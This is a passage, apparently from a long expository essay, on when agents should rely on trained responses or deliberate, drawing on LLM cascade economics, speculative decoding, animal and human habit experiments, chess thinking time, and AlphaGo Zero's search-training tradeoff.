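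The library size at which this happens is less clear. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, picked the right skill more than 90% of the time from libraries of up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from 200. *Skill-Use* (2026) found most of the decline between one skill and ten, particularly in weaker models, and little further change up to 30. In that study too, the agents usually failed by opening no skill rather than the wrong one. These agents therefore fail to use knowledge they already have, whereas PRODIGY's surplus rules slowed it down.

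### Passing on the unusual problems

An agent doesn't have to store every answer if it can ask someone who knows. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) uses this idea to explain why firms have layers. It is hard to match each problem with a person who can solve it, since it isn't obvious who that is. In the model, production workers therefore learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists.

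Suppose a repair technician needs ten hours to learn how to fix a certain fault, while asking a specialist takes half an hour of their combined time. She should learn the repair if she expects to meet the fault more than 20 times. If a better phone system cuts each call to six minutes, that threshold rises to 100, so technicians will learn fewer repairs and ask for help more often. A better manual has the opposite effect. If it halves the learning time instead, the threshold falls to ten.

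Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, review the research that followed and report that early empirical work confirmed many of the theory's main implications. The theory assumes, however, that workers can tell when a problem is beyond them, and a technician who mistakes a difficult fault for one they can fix will not call the specialist.

AI engineers build a similar arrangement called a *cascade*. A cheap model tries every task and passes it to a more expensive model when its confidence in its answer is low. (A router, by contrast, chooses a model before any of them has tried the task.) If the cheap model costs 1 per task, the expensive one costs 100, and the cascade escalates 15% of tasks, the average cost per task is 1 + 0.15 × 100 = 16, which is 84 less than sending every task to the expensive model.

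Now suppose that 2% of all tasks end in an unnoticed error that the expensive model would have avoided. These errors cancel the whole saving once each one costs 4,200, which is only 42 cents if the expensive model costs one cent per task.

In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) found a limit of about this size with real models. They define the price of error as the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake. On the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark, with free waiting time, sending everything straight to the large model was generally better than a cascade once the price of error exceeded about 10 cents. Because the large model was slow, the limit rose to $10 when a minute of waiting cost 50 cents, and to $1,000 when a minute cost $10.

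They estimate the price of an error in medical diagnosis at about $333, based on the average malpractice payment and the chance that a mistake leads to a lawsuit. This figure leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. They advise that anyone automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available. The models and prices are from 2025, and the test used only hard questions, which puts cascades at a disadvantage because they save most on easy ones.

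### Confidence, shared errors and the cost of checking

An average cost of 16 per task is worth little if the cascade escalates the wrong tasks. Suppose the cheap model gets 10% of all tasks wrong and the expensive one always succeeds. To leave only 2% of tasks wrong, the cascade must catch four fifths of the cheap model's errors in the 15% of tasks it escalates. If it escalated 15% at random, 8.5% of all tasks would stay wrong, and the saving over always using the expensive model would disappear once an error cost about 990. The average cost per task would still be 16, so it wouldn't show whether the cascade was escalating the right tasks.

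Zellinger and Thomson prove a formula for this. Let *d* be the share of tasks the cascade escalates:

cascade's error rate = (1 − *d*) × cheap model's error rate + *d* × expensive model's error rate − *S* + *B*

Here *S* is the covariance between escalation and the cheap model's errors, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. *B* is the covariance between escalation and the expensive model's errors. In the example, the first two terms come to 8.5%, *S* is 6.5% and *B* is zero, which leaves 2%.

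The best model to start a cascade with is sometimes one that judges its own answers well, even if another cheap model is more accurate. In Zellinger and Thomson's tests, Llama 3.1 405B did worse on its own than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but was much better at judging whether its answers were right. A cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B did better than the large model it deferred to did alone in most of the scenarios they tried, including some in which an error cost $10,000. One reason for caution is that Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers in the study, although it was given the correct solutions.

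When both models fail on the same tasks, the cascade wastes 100 each time it escalates a task that the expensive model also gets wrong. But an unnoticed error by the cheap model does no extra damage if the expensive model would have made it too. If that is true of half the unnoticed errors in the earlier example, the saving lasts until an error costs 8,400 instead of 4,200.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) measured the gains from escalation in practice, using eight models and five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Cascades of two models were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model improved average accuracy in only 17 of 135 comparisons, by at most 0.43 points.

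Bouchard then simulated better confidence scores to find out why. With the real scores, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one between 63% and 80% of the time. When he raised this to 90% with scores that reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model added between 0.44 and 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. When the scores also reflected how hard a question was for all the models, the gain vanished, even though the scores predicted the current model's errors just as well. Whether a cascade should pass a question on depends on whether another model would do better, which can't be judged from a score that only picks out hard questions.

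If no model in a cascade is likely to get a question right, the cheap model can reasonably decline to answer it instead of passing it on. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) tested this on six benchmarks. Compared with a cascade in which only the last model could decline, early abstention reduced cost by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0% on average, but left 4.1% more questions unanswered. That trade-off makes sense when a person can take over, but less so when the user needs some answer immediately.

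The firm could also pay to check the answers it doesn't escalate. Suppose a check costs 5 and catches three quarters of the unnoticed errors, and the firm sends those tasks to the expensive model. The average cost rises from 16 to 21.75, and unnoticed errors fall from 2% of tasks to 0.5%. This is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 383. The value of checking depends largely on whether it is easier than doing the work. Anyone can quickly try a safe's combination, but checking a legal opinion properly may take nearly as long as writing it.

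Passing on a task also means passing on its background. If bringing the expensive model up to date costs 30 for each escalated task, the cascade's average cost rises by only 4.5, because only 15% of tasks are escalated. Explanation adds more to the average when an expensive model delegates to a cheaper one, since it has to explain every task it delegates. Suppose a subtask would cost 100 on the expensive model and 1 on the cheaper one. If explaining the subtask costs 20 and checking the result costs 30, delegating saves 49. If they cost 60 and 50, delegating costs 111 in total, so the expensive model should do the subtask itself. The best tasks to delegate are therefore long and self-contained, with results that are easy to check.

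### Speculative decoding: delegation with an exact check

In speculative decoding, a widely used technique, the check is exact and takes almost no extra time. A language model normally needs one pass for each new token. With a large model, much of the time for each pass is spent moving data from memory to the processor, not on arithmetic, so the processor often has spare capacity. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses that capacity to check several tokens at once.

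A small model first drafts a few tokens, one after another. The large model then runs once over the whole draft and computes its own probabilities at every position. It accepts the draft tokens in order until it rejects one, then replaces that token with its own and discards the rest. If it rejects none, it adds one more token at the end. Each pass of the large model therefore produces at least one token, as it would without the draft.

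The rule for rejecting tokens makes the check exact. Suppose the next word must be "tea" or "coffee", and the small model gives "tea" a probability of 80% while the large model gives it 60%. The large model keeps every draft of "coffee", because it gives that word a higher probability (40%) than the small model does (20%). It keeps a draft of "tea" only three times in four, which is 60% divided by 80%, and otherwise writes "coffee". "Tea" then appears 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%, as if the large model had written alone. This works for any small model, although a bad one saves less time.

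Let *a* be the probability that the large model keeps a draft token and *g* the number of tokens in a draft. If *a* is the same for every token, independently of the others, then:

average tokens per pass of the large model = (1 − *a*<sup>*g*+1</sup>) / (1 − *a*)

In the example, *a* is 0.8 because the large model keeps "tea" in 60% of cases and "coffee" in another 20%. If the small model drafts four tokens at a time, each pass of the large model produces 3.36 tokens on average. If the small model also takes 5% as long per token as the large one, the two together generate text about 2.8 times as fast as the large model alone.

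The technique saves time but adds arithmetic, because the large model processes every draft token, including those it discards. In this example, it does about one and a half times as much arithmetic as it would alone, and a lower *a* would waste more. Leviathan and colleagues prove that, given enough spare capacity, some draft length saves time whenever *a* exceeds the ratio of the small model's time per token to the large model's.

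In their own tests on translation and summarising, a model with 11 billion parameters ran two to three times as fast. Replacing the small model with a simple table of which word tends to follow which would still have made translation about 1.25 times as fast. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured a less favourable pair, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found an *a* of about 0.54, with slightly higher values for chat than for mathematics. With drafts of four, the formula gives only 2.1 tokens per pass. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that at an *a* of 0.8, the method would double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token.

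Speculative decoding has no equivalent of the 2% of errors that nobody notices, so the small model remains worth using however serious an error would be. But the check only guarantees that the text is what the large model might have written, so the faster text will be wrong as often as the large model's own. The method also depends on checking several tokens in about the time it takes to write one, and most delegated work, such as a plan or a research report, has no such check.

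### A few decisions can use most of the computation

In the cascade, the expensive model handles 15% of the tasks but accounts for 15 of the 16 units spent on an average task, or 94%. Deliberation can account for an even larger share while handling fewer decisions. Suppose an agent settles 95% of its decisions with trained responses that use 1 unit of computation each, and deliberates on the other 5%, using 500 units each time. Over 100 decisions, trained responses use 95 units and deliberation uses 2,500, or about 96% of the total. At these rates, deliberating on one decision in 500 would be enough to use half the computation.

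Deliberation's share also depends on whether one counts the computation used for training. If training adds 10 units per decision, the share falls from 96% to 70%.

### What moves the mix

Improving a trained response can make deliberation less worthwhile. If the building firm's program made errors in 0.5% of house quotes instead of 2%, its average cost per quote would fall from 101 to 26, and the firm should stop working the quotes out.

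But deliberation is made of trained responses, so it improves when they do. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time, the argument succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. If a right answer is worth $200, a wrong one does no harm, and the thinking costs $100, the argument is worth starting only after the improvement. Better trained responses can therefore replace deliberation on easy problems and also make it worthwhile on hard ones.

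Deliberation becomes more attractive when it costs less. If working out a kitchen quote cost 10 instead of 100, the firm should work out every one, because the program costs 11 per quote once its errors are included. But cheaper deliberation can also make training cheaper, since worked-out answers can serve as training examples. If the original 100,000 paid for 1,000 such examples, they would now cost 10,000. For small jobs, on which an error loses only 100, training would still pay for itself, but after 1,429 quotes instead of 1,031.

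Deliberation's share of computation can change differently from its share of decisions. Suppose the agent that deliberates on 5% of its decisions comes to need only 50 units of computation per deliberation, down from 500. If it still deliberates on 5% of its decisions, deliberation's share of computation falls from 96% to 72%. If it instead deliberates on half its decisions, that share rises to 98%, and deliberation uses the same total computation as before.

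An agent should usually put more resources into accuracy when the stakes rise. Zellinger and Thomson compared models that write long reasoning before they answer with models that don't. On hard mathematics questions, the reasoning models were the better value once an error cost more than about 20 cents, as long as waiting was free. With a substantial price on waiting, the threshold was $10 or more. High stakes often come with urgency, as they did for the patient who could not breathe, and then delay does more harm, as does a mistake.

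More training can also improve accuracy. Suppose the building firm could spend 1,000,000 on a program that gets only 0.1% of house quotes wrong. Each quote would then cost 6 on average, and the program would pay for itself after about 10,600 quotes. Although the stakes on each house are the same, a local builder who prices 50 houses a year should work out each quote, while a national company that prices 50,000 should buy the program.

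The theory alone can't predict whether an agent will deliberate more or less as it becomes more capable, because that depends on how fast each method improves, how well the agent can tell which cases need more thought, and which problems it takes on. If the building firm used a better program only for kitchens, it would deliberate less every year. But it might deliberate more if it used the time it saved to bid for bridges, which nobody there had priced before, even though the program and the cost of thinking were the same.

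## Experiments: how people and animals divide habit from planning

A rat that presses a lever for food looks much the same whether it is trying to get the food or repeating a movement that has produced food before. Psychologists tell the two apart by making the food unattractive and watching whether the rat still presses.

### The devaluation test

Drummond and Niv (2024) trace the old disagreement behind this test to two American psychologists. Edward Tolman thought that a rat learns what its action leads to, so it should press less as soon as it stops wanting the food. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens the link between a situation and a movement, so the rat should keep pressing.

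*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version of the experiment. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then take it away from the lever and either let it eat pellets until it is full or make it feel sick after eating them. Finally, they return it to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, because if pellets still came, even a rat acting from habit could taste them, dislike them and learn to stop pressing.

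Both psychologists turned out to be partly right. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed a lever much less for a food they no longer wanted, while extensively trained rats pressed about as often as before. An extensively trained rat has learned that the pellets are bad, but its pressing doesn't draw on that knowledge. Psychologists call such behavior a habit.

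Brain damage can remove either habit or planning and leave the other in control. If a rat has damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, its lever pressing stays sensitive to the value of the food however long it trains. After damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, even a moderately trained rat keeps pressing when the food has lost its value. Habit and planning therefore seem to depend on at least partly separate circuits.

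Long training does not always produce a habit. Rats that can choose between two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. There is some evidence that the last action before the food, such as putting the head into the food tray, stays sensitive when the earlier lever press does not. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol over at least 100 sessions still pressed the lever less after drinking some alcohol. Some rats had moved towards habit since an earlier test, and others had moved away from it.

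### Why a habit takes over, and when

Daw and colleagues explain this pattern with two controllers that estimate the value of each action differently. The first learns that pressing the lever brings a pellet to the tray and that going to the tray then brings food, and it works out the value of pressing by searching along this chain to the end. If the pellet becomes worthless, so does pressing. The second stores one number for each action, its *cached value*, which records how well the action has tended to turn out. This number contains no information about pellets, so it stays high until the rat presses again and gets something it doesn't want.

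Each controller has its own source of error. Following a chain of consequences introduces some inaccuracy at every step, even after practice. Looking up a stored number introduces almost none, but the number takes a lot of experience to learn, because information about a reward passes back through the sequence one action at a time. In the model, each controller tracks the uncertainty of its estimate, and the brain uses the estimate with the smaller variance.

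Suppose the search estimate and the stored value both start with a variance of 0.04. Search learns quickly, and its variance soon falls to 0.01, but calculation errors keep it from falling further. The stored value improves more slowly, but its variance eventually reaches 0.005. Search controls the lever early in training, and habit takes over once the stored value's variance drops below 0.01.

The model also accounts for the exceptions. Search stays accurate for the last action before the food because valuing that action takes fewer steps. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, and old experience loses relevance because the world may change, so the stored values may never become accurate enough to take over from search. Simulations of the model reproduced all of this, though Daw and colleagues built it to explain results they already knew and aimed for the right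 pattern rather than exact response rates.

In this model, both controllers serve the same goals, and habit takes over when it is expected to be more accurate. Economists have sometimes instead described habit as an impulsive force that interferes with reason. Daw and colleagues add that a brain could search part of the way and use stored values for the rest, and could compare the likely gain from searching further with the time and energy it would take. That comparison would bring the model close to Russell and Wefald's value of computation.

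It is less certain that the brain contains anything that makes such comparisons. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, nobody knows whether an arbitrator regulates the two systems. The injuries show that either kind of control can operate alone, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem for a mechanism that chooses between them.

### Trying to give people habits

People clearly have habits, but experiments using the devaluation test have not reliably produced them through longer training. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys to earn two snacks. Those who trained for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than those who trained for one, which suggested that longer training had made the key presses habitual. Between 2011 and 2016, De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits this way and failed each time.

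In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised each response twice and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. Responses on that side fell by 74 percentage points on average and on the other side by 2, with no reliable difference between the two practice groups. A version with unpleasant noises and up to 96 repetitions showed no clearer difference. In a third experiment, 43 people earned coins by pressing keys, and some of the coins then lost their value. People did as well with responses they had practised 160 times as with those practised 32 times.

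The last two experiments copied Tricomi's. In the larger one, people who trained for three days pressed about 8,600 times on average, and those who trained for one day pressed about 1,900 times. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had just eaten their fill of, and the drop was similar in each. In three of the five experiments, the data were about four times as likely if extra training had no effect on people's sensitivity as if it had an effect.

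De Wit and colleagues offer several explanations. The training may have been too short, since one diary study found that everyday habits take an average of 66 days to form. Three of their tasks also let people choose between two responses, which protects rats from forming habits. People may also have formed habits but easily overridden them. The test cannot settle this, because a person who keeps responding may have a strong habit or weak control over it. They therefore suggest that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often do badly on such tests, may have weak control over their habits rather than unusually strong ones.

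Later attempts have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* trained people through a phone game instead of in the laboratory, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who got the most practice and rewards, were more likely to stay sensitive. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses in a session of about an hour, but excluded about half the participants in one experiment and 30% in the next. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, in which pressing starts to prevent the reward, and did not detect habits.

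So the number of times a person has repeated an action seems to be a poor guide, by itself, to whether they have stopped considering its consequences. The London commuters kept to their routes for years, but De Wit's volunteers could stop making a response they had made thousands of times once they had a clear reason to.

### Do higher stakes produce more planning?

Researchers who study people often use the *two-step task* to estimate how much of a person's behaviour comes from planning. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a version set in space. The player picks one of two spaceships. One flies to the first planet 70% of the time and to the second planet otherwise, and the other does the reverse. On arrival, the player picks one of two aliens. Each alien's chance of handing over treasure drifts slowly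 between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

The most informative trials are those in which a ship flies to the planet it visits less often and the player finds treasure there. A player who relies on stored values will pick the same ship again because it led to treasure. A player who plans will switch to the other ship, which is more likely to fly to that planet. Most adults do some of both, and researchers estimate the mixture from hundreds of choices.

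Planning in this task depends on mental resources that other tasks also use. When players had to keep two numbers in mind while playing, their choices showed almost no sign of planning. Magnetic pulses that disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex also made people rely more on stored values, and children showed hardly any planning.

If planning takes effort, people should do more of it when more money is at stake. The original task was a poor test of this, because when Kool and colleagues simulated players ranging from pure habit to pure planning, the planners earned no more. They therefore designed a new version, presented in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), in which planning does earn more treasure. Each round begins with one of two pairs of ships, and each ship always flies to the same planet. A player who finds a rich planet with the first pair can use that knowledge when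 the second pair appears, because one of those ships goes there too. A player who relies only on stored values has to learn about each pair separately.

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, then varied the stakes in both versions. Before some rounds, players got a signal that their winnings would be multiplied by five. Higher stakes led them to plan more in the new version but made no difference in the original, where planning earned nothing extra. If money simply made people try harder, they should have planned more in both.

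People may also be able to learn when planning is useful without any such signal. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, varied how much the task rewarded planning, and conclude that these demands guide people's choice of strategy. But higher stakes do not improve every kind of control. Algermissen and den Ouden, in *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, studied people's tendency to act when they could win a reward and hold back when they could be punished, even when the opposite would be better. Their 55 participants responded more slowly when the stakes were high, but were no better at resisting the tendency.

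Researchers have also questioned what the two-step task measures. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) use simulations to show that strategies without any planning can look like planning under some conditions. For example, a player might learn the rule "while the first planet is rich, take the left ship" and follow it without thinking about where the ship goes.

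The measure of habit is even less reliable. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies in which, as expected, people who planned more in the two-step task were also more sensitive to devaluation. But reliance on stored values did not predict insensitivity in any of them. In the phone study, players whose learning relied more on stored values were more likely to stay sensitive. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue on more general grounds that habits and stored values match only weakly. The stakes experiments therefore give fairly good evidence about when people plan, but less evidence about what they do otherwise.

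### Learning how to think

A player who plans only when planning is worth the effort must somehow judge in advance when it will be. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), suggest that people learn to make this judgement from experience. After trying several strategies on many problems, a person can predict from a problem's visible features how well each strategy would do and how long it would take. The person then uses the strategy with the best predicted result after subtracting the value of the time it would take. The prediction is itself a learned response, so it takes little effort and avoids a regress of deciding how to decide.

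In one experiment, people had to put lists in order. One method swaps neighbouring items while moving back and forth along the list, which is fast if the list is already nearly in order. The other sorts small groups and then merges them, which is better for long, jumbled lists. People who had practised both methods tended to pick the one that suited the list.

Many psychologists divide thought into a fast, error-prone system and a slow, accurate one, but it isn't obvious why there should be two systems instead of one or a hundred. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual-Process Theories* (2021), Smitha Milli, Lieder and Griffiths explain that a mind might have only a few because choosing between them gets harder as their number grows.

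Suppose a mind with one way of thinking earns an average of 6 points per problem, a second way raises this to 9, and a third to 9.5. If the effort of choosing between them takes off 1 point for each additional way, the net results are 6, 8 and 7.5, so two is the best number. Milli and colleagues find that the best number depends on how much the problems vary and how hard it is to tell which way of thinking suits each one. Under a plausible range of conditions, the best design combines a fast system that doesn't deliberate with a slower one that does. Similarly, in Bouchard's cascades of language models, a third model rarely helped when the confidence scores couldn't be used to tell where it would be useful.

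The argument shows that a division into two systems could be efficient, but it doesn't show that the brain is divided this way. Other principles may lead to a similar division. For example, *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) starts from the idea that a mind should describe its own behaviour as briefly as it can, and applies this idea to tasks including the two-step task.

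Lieder and Griffiths have responded to the worry that resource-rational analysis could make any behaviour look optimal. They say it is a method for building models, and that each model can still turn out to be wrong. How easily a model can fail depends on how its estimates of mental effort are obtained. In the stakes experiments, Kool and colleagues inferred the effort of planning from the choices they wanted to explain. They had less freedom because they had to explain both versions of the task with the same idea, but measuring the effort directly would be better.

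### Thinking time in online chess

Chess makes such a measurement possible, because thinking uses up time on the clock, and running short of time can lose the game. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, including Griffiths, (2025) analysed 12.5 million games from 2019 on the website Lichess, with time limits from one minute per player upwards.

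They used a chess program, Stockfish, to estimate the benefit of thinking about each move. For every position, they compared the move the program chose when looking one step ahead with the move it chose when searching to a depth of 15. The benefit was the difference in the chance of winning between the two moves. In one position, the one-step search chose to take a pawn with the queen, which allowed the opponent to force checkmate. The deeper search found a queen move that prevented the checkmate, so the benefit of thinking was large. In another position, both searches chose the same move, so there was no benefit.

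Chess players thought longer when thinking was worth more, under all 11 time limits. When the benefit of thinking rose from 0 to 40 percentage points in the chance of winning, average thinking time rose by about 0.7 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The link was modestly stronger among better players, which suggests that part of skill at chess is knowing when to think.

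A player can't know the benefit of thinking before doing it, so the researchers calculated a second measure, the benefit a player could expect while still unsure how good each move was. This predicted thinking times better. Players spent longer even on positions where their first choice was already the best, if several other moves looked close enough to need checking. The extra thought didn't improve their choice, but it was reasonable given what they knew.

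Russek and colleagues estimated how much using time lowers a player's chance of winning by counting how often players with a given position and a given amount of time left went on to win. They did not use thinking times, so they could not adjust the estimate to fit the behaviour. Each further second spent lowered the chance of winning by more than the one before, and the loss was greater when less time was left. A player who responded well to these losses would think longer as the benefit of thinking rose, but by smaller and smaller amounts, which is roughly what people did.

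The match was far from perfect. For the same position and the same time left, the calculated policy would be the same in a three-minute game and a ten-minute game, but people behaved differently in the two. They also adjusted too little as their time ran down. Their slowest moves came in the middle of the game, perhaps because they had learned their openings beforehand. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may store a typical thinking time for each kind of game, which would be another trained response that controls deliberation. They had no direct evidence for this, and they note that people often respond more slowly when there are more options or the options are harder to compare, regardless of what they give up by taking longer.

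More thinking time can help tournament players even if their slowest moves are their worst. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* describes a study of professional tournaments in which moves that took longer were worse on average, even among positions of equal objective difficulty. But players decide when to stop thinking. They move quickly when a good move is clear to them, and a long think is often a sign that they are in trouble. Silicon Canals reports that players with a larger total allowance of time made better moves, even though the moves they spent longest on within a game tended to be worse.

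### Experts look further ahead

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found that experts plan further ahead than beginners, which suggests that practice does not simply replace thinking with habit. They used a game similar to noughts and crosses, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 10<sup>16</sup> possible positions, too many for anyone to memorise.

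The researchers used a computer model to infer how far ahead people were thinking, since they couldn't observe it directly. The model gives each position a quick score based on patterns such as three pieces in a row, then searches the most promising continuations. It sometimes misses a pattern, as people do. The researchers adjusted the model to match each person's moves and recorded the length of the best line of play it found, which they call *planning depth*. The model predicted about 41% of people's moves in new positions and, less precisely, how long they took and where they looked.

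Thirty people then played over five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth also rose by a little under one move between their first 20 games and games 81 to 100.

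As they improved, both groups looked further ahead but spent less time on each move, so whether they deliberated more depends on the measure. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that matter in the game, and van Opheusden and colleagues think this lets them evaluate more positions per second. If so, practice improved the trained responses that make up each step of thinking, and the players used some of the time saved to take more steps.

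The model estimates that people plan four to six moves ahead, but the exact depth is uncertain. The estimate is higher than what people report, partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. Adding a rule for stopping earlier lowered the estimates, but experts still planned further ahead than beginners. In another experiment, people given 20 seconds per move planned further ahead than people given 5, but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

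This result is the main counterexample in these studies to the idea that skilled people deliberate less. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, agree that the players searched more deeply as they improved, although Gobet's theory of expertise emphasises pattern recognition. Later work is consistent with the result. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* finds that people new to a game imagine a few quick, shallow continuations. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people traced routes on a phone to collect up to eight gems, and planned further ahead when the route required it. Schut, Russek and colleagues, in *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*, report that players who think longer also improve more, so deliberation can produce the practice that later makes deliberation faster.

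The rats and the players differ mainly in what they were practising. The rats faced the same lever every time, so a stored answer was enough. The players kept meeting new positions for which they had no stored answer, and with practice they learned to think about them more efficiently. A hundred games is also much less than a lifetime of play, so we can infer little from the result about whether planning depth keeps rising in people who have mastered a game.

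### From brains to other agents

Daw and colleagues' argument applies to any agent, with or without neurons, whose searches pick up errors at each step and whose stored values take a lot of experience to learn. Such an agent has reason to search at first, rely on stored values later, and return to search when its surroundings change. Milli's argument is equally general, since any system with several ways of thinking has to choose between them.

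The point at which habit overtakes planning depends on the hardware. People almost stop planning when they have to remember two numbers, which is no burden for a computer. A computer can also follow a long chain of consequences without losing its place, so planning may stay competitive for longer. But trained responses also have an advantage in machines, because a program can practise millions of times and then be copied, while every rat has to learn about the lever for itself. We can't infer how much a machine would rely on habit from the 65% of everyday behaviours that habit triggered in Rebar's study, or how many systems it would have from the brain's apparent division into two.

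The devaluation test may be more useful than any of these numbers, since it requires no knowledge of how the agent works inside. An experimenter can teach any agent to pursue a result, tell it that the result has lost its value, withhold further feedback and see whether its behaviour changes. De Wit's warning would still apply. An agent that kept pursuing the result might have an unusually strong trained response, or it might be bad at working out what the loss of value meant for its actions, and the two faults would need different fixes.

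## Experiments: how far training can replace deliberation

Many board-game programs combine a neural network, which responds to a position at once, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers can turn off the search and let the network play alone. The loss of strength measures how much deliberation was adding to the trained response. Nobody can similarly switch off a person's ability to plan and leave the rest of the mind as it was.

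### How search trains a network

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained its neural network on its own searches. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. The program then runs simulations (1,600 per move during training), each following a sequence of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. At every step, the program favours moves that have led to good positions so far, moves the network rates as probable, and moves it has rarely tried. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds the result to the average for each move along the way.

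Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70%, B 20% and C 10%. The first simulations mostly try A, but they find a strong reply to it, so A's average falls and the program switches to B. If 300 of the 1,600 simulations start with A, 1,200 with B and 100 with C, the search gives the three moves probabilities of 19%, 75% and 6%. Training then moves the network's immediate response closer to these figures and its estimate of winning closer to the game's actual result. In a similar position, the network proposes B immediately, and the search can concentrate on what happens after B.

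Deliberation therefore produces the data used to train the response, and the improved response makes the next search stronger. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher. In its first run, the program began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. If a game lasts 200 moves, with 1,600 simulations per move, that makes about 1.6 trillion simulations. The program then won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

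The researchers also trained a network on the moves of human experts. It predicted expert moves better than the self-taught program did, but within a day the self-taught program was beating it. Learning from searches that kept improving seems to have worked better than copying good players.

In a second run, a larger network trained for 40 days. With five seconds of search per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 200-point advantage wins about three games in four, and the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although a gap that large is impossible to check directly.

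The network was still a strong player without search. AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144. Training had replaced nearly everything that search added to the older program, but adding search to the new network still raised its rating by 2,130 points.

AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn them early. "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" calls this surprising but does not explain it. Ladders may be easy to follow stone by stone but hard to judge at a glance. If so, they are the sort of problem where training would replace search last.

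### An exchange rate between training and search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, using the method of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. He then varied the number of positions the programs examined before each move from one to 512. On the largest board, ten times as much training computation let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search computation, until the search was down to a single position.

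Even if every tenfold increase in training cuts search by the same factor, each increase must be used more times than the last before it saves computation overall. Suppose training a program takes 1 million units of computation and its search takes 225 units per move. Ten times as much training adds 9 million units and reduces the search to 15 units per move, so it saves computation overall after about 43,000 moves. Another tenfold increase adds 90 million units and saves only 14 units per move, so it needs about 6.4 million moves. That is 150 times as many, because the additional training takes ten times as much computation and saves a fifteenth as much per move. Replacing the last of the search therefore makes sense only for decisions that come up an enormous number of times.

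Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take far less compute than gaining it through training. He suggests that the difference is smaller than he expected because search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all positions.

Hex on a 9 by 9 board is also small enough for the best programs to play perfectly, and search cannot improve on perfect play. Each additional row and column multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by about seven. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similarly regular gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, but the figure of 15 for 10 comes from Hex alone.

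### Chess without search

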